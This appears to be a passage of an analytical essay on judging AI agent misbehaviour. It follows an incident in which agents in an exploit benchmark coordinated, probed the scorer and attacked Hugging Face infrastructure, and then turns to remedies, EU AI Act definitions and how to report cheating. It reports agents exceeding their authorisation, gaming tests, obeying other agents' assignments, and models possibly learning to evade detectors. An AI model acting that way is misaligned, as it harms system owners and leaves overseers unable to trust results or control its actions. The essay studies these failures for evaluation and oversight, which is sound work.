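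METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that their goal was to steal solutions to the benchmark. Cotra, who wrote the METR report with two colleagues, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she assumed the same before they investigated.

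The best evidence for this is that the agents had little need to steal flags, because within hours of starting to exchange messages they had found a general way to work out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they mistakenly believed that a scorer would examine the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check. Given their belief, they lacked information about the scorer. This inference relies on Dennett's intentional stance, since it assumes that agents don't usually go to great trouble to get what they already have.

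The investigators also examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label each agent's apparent motives, and an agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
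| Exploring in the hope of finding something | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts alone barely distinguish the first two motives. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to assign each agent a primary motive, it assigned understanding the scorer to about 60% and finding solutions or records to about 30%. METR adds that the two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want to read another agent's record to learn how the scorer had treated it. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that old logs might contain something new, and that its own large budget could help the others.

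The labels are also weak evidence because the investigators had no time to check them in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out. The other model, an unreleased one that OpenAI had built for research, accounted for nearly all the rest, and the investigators couldn't question it or run it again.

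The agents' written reasoning is probably better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, especially as OpenAI tries not to train its models on how that reasoning looks. But an agent may not have acted on the reason it wrote down, as Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it implies. The investigators also couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave that out. One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the kind of access that transport accident investigators have.

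It is much clearer that the agents exceeded their authorisation. The instructions limited them to the specified weakness. In the samples the investigators checked, agents often acknowledged that their actions were not intended, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. An evaluator can therefore confidently report a serious breach of authorisation while still being unsure which goal led to it.

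### From the breach to the remedy

These cases suggest a procedure for judging behaviour that an agent was not supposed to show.

1. Name the standard that the agent breached, and say who set it. As the five standards for the edited test showed, one action can meet some standards and violate others.
2. State the rival explanations, including those on which the agent had no unusual goal.
3. Say what each explanation predicts if conditions change, preferably before running the test.
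4. Choose a remedy that fits the explanation that survives.

The first step identifies two breaches by the Hugging Face agents. They broke the rules that the benchmark's makers had set for the task, and they entered computers without authorisation.

The second step is harder. A commenter on Cotra's post suggests that each agent was only trying very hard to complete its own task, and exchanged messages and hid information because doing so helped. Cotra and her colleagues think that many agents also wanted to help one another, since some ended their own runs early to get information for the rest. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of these agents believed they had already lost their own chance of passing and so had little to give up. A third possibility is that the agents tended to do whatever other agents assigned to them. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that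 training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

The three explanations make different predictions about what an agent would do in a sealed copy of the test that has no connection to real systems.

| Change | Wants to pass its own task | Wants the other agents to succeed | Does what other agents assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that the scorer checks only the flag | Submits the flag | Tells the others, then submits | Continues with its assignment |
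| It has a valid solution, and the others ask it to stay and help | Submits at once | Stays | Stays |
| The others assign it something that clearly helps nobody | Refuses | Refuses | Does it |

As in laboratory tests of goals, an agent might not believe what the experimenter told it about the scorer, so she would also have to check whether it did. She should expect some agents to have mixed goals, such as one that cares mostly about its own task but helps others when it has time left over.

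The right response depends on what caused the behaviour. If the specification was faulty, the developers should correct it. The makers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as intended, and METR thinks this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. Developers could remove those tasks, or give credit to an agent that reports a task as impossible. *ImpossibleBench* found that giving GPT-5 a way to report the problem greatly reduced its cheating. But the agents' instructions had already ruled out other routes, so the impossible tasks explain why the agents had an opportunity to cheat but don't show that they misunderstood the rules.

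If something malfunctioned, the developers should repair or restore it. For example, an agent might lose an instruction because a software fault deletes part of its memory, and retraining the model wouldn't fix that fault. In the July incident, the test environment as a whole malfunctioned, because it was supposed to keep the agents apart and didn't. The shared service through which they exchanged messages had not malfunctioned, because its makers had not designed it to isolate users from one another, so an engineer who looked only for broken parts could easily miss the fault.

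If the agent has a misaligned goal, it may be working exactly as training shaped it, and correcting a few tasks will remove only some of its opportunities to pursue that goal. The developers then need to change the training and restrict what the agent can access until tests in new conditions show that the change worked. But if they penalise only the cheating they detect, they could teach the agent to hide it.

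More than one diagnosis can be right, and developers shouldn't wait for a complete explanation before they stop an attack. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model, encrypted it and denied its own researchers access to it. This made the model safe, but nobody could then carry out the third step on it. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident, search their training data and, for the most thorough investigations, retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It also wants them to check whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause.

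### A purpose in the provider's own words

The first step requires someone to have set a standard, and the law sometimes specifies who. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends and specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". This resembles the intentional theory of function, except that the intention has to appear in documents, so an inspector can read it without having to guess what anyone was thinking.

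Whether the X-ray network has performed badly depends on those documents. If the firm's brochure offers a network that detects pneumonia in any hospital, the network performs badly when it misses a case in the hospital that uses no markers. If the instructions restrict it to hospitals that use markers, the same miss falls outside its intended purpose. The Act classes such use as "reasonably foreseeable misuse" if it may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A firm that sells the restricted network to a hospital without markers should be able to foresee that the hospital will use it this way.

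White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the idea of foreseeable misuse for leaving businesses unsure whether the provider, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) or a third party determines the intention, and whether anyone has to state it in advance. The Act's definition of intended purpose answers much of this, since it says that the provider determines the intention and lists the documents that specify it. The definition helps less when those documents are vague or contradict one another.

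General-purpose models are a bigger difficulty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, observes that the concept of intended purpose comes from product safety law and fits these models awkwardly. He reports that some providers were already trying to reduce their legal exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies. A provider that sets the standard for its own product can set it low. Even when a provider honestly states that a model is for "software development", an evaluator still needs the instructions of the person who gave the model its task to know whether it may edit a test.

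Some parts of the Act don't depend on purpose. For example, it defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain results, such as a death or serious harm to property. Officials can therefore treat an event as a serious incident before anyone has decided whether the system malfunctioned.

### Counting events or judging them

An evaluator could go further and leave words such as "cheating" and "misaligned" out of her reports, saying only that an agent changed a certain file or connected to a certain computer. Two people who read the same log should then count the same number of these actions, and readers wouldn't infer a motive from a word like "sabotage". A company could also commit in advance to a clear threshold, such as stopping a test whenever an agent connects to a computer that isn't on an approved list. A descriptive rule is best for this kind of alarm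 because the people who respond to it have no time to debate what the agent wanted.

Descriptive reports are less useful for deciding what a result means. The scores on SWE-bench Verified were descriptive and easy to repeat, but misleading because many of the tests were bad. Thresholds have a similar weakness. Suppose a company promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that line if cheating counted as failure, and above it if METR discarded the cheating runs or counted them as successes. The threshold is only as clear as the rule for classifying runs, and a company that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have a reason to count cheating as failure.

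People can also make normative judgements in a repeatable way. OpenAI's engineers had no formula for a correct solution, but several of them reviewed each problem independently and another team checked the faults they found. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales. "Overreach" is how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended, and "deceptiveness" is what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Both terms are openly normative, and METR gives examples of each, such as circumventing safeguards and lying to users. Other people can apply the scales to the same incidents and see where they disagree. The overreach scale could be improved by rating separately how far an agent went and whether it knew it was going too far, since knowledge is a claim about its state of mind and needs different evidence.

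It therefore seems best to publish the log and the judgement together. An evaluator can describe what the agent did, say which standard she thinks it breached, give her view of its goal, and say how confident she is in that view. Where reasonable people would classify the behaviour differently, she can report the result under each classification, as METR did with its three time horizons. A reader who rejects her view of what counts as cheating can still use her data.

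Explicit standards for behaviour matter most when measured misbehaviour falls. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR could become more concerned if future models show much less misbehaviour, since those models might have learned to evade detection. An honest model and a skilfully deceptive one could both meet a target such as "evaluators flag fewer than 1% of runs". To tell them apart, evaluators have to look for cheating that their detectors miss, and they can't do that if "cheating" means only what the detectors flag.
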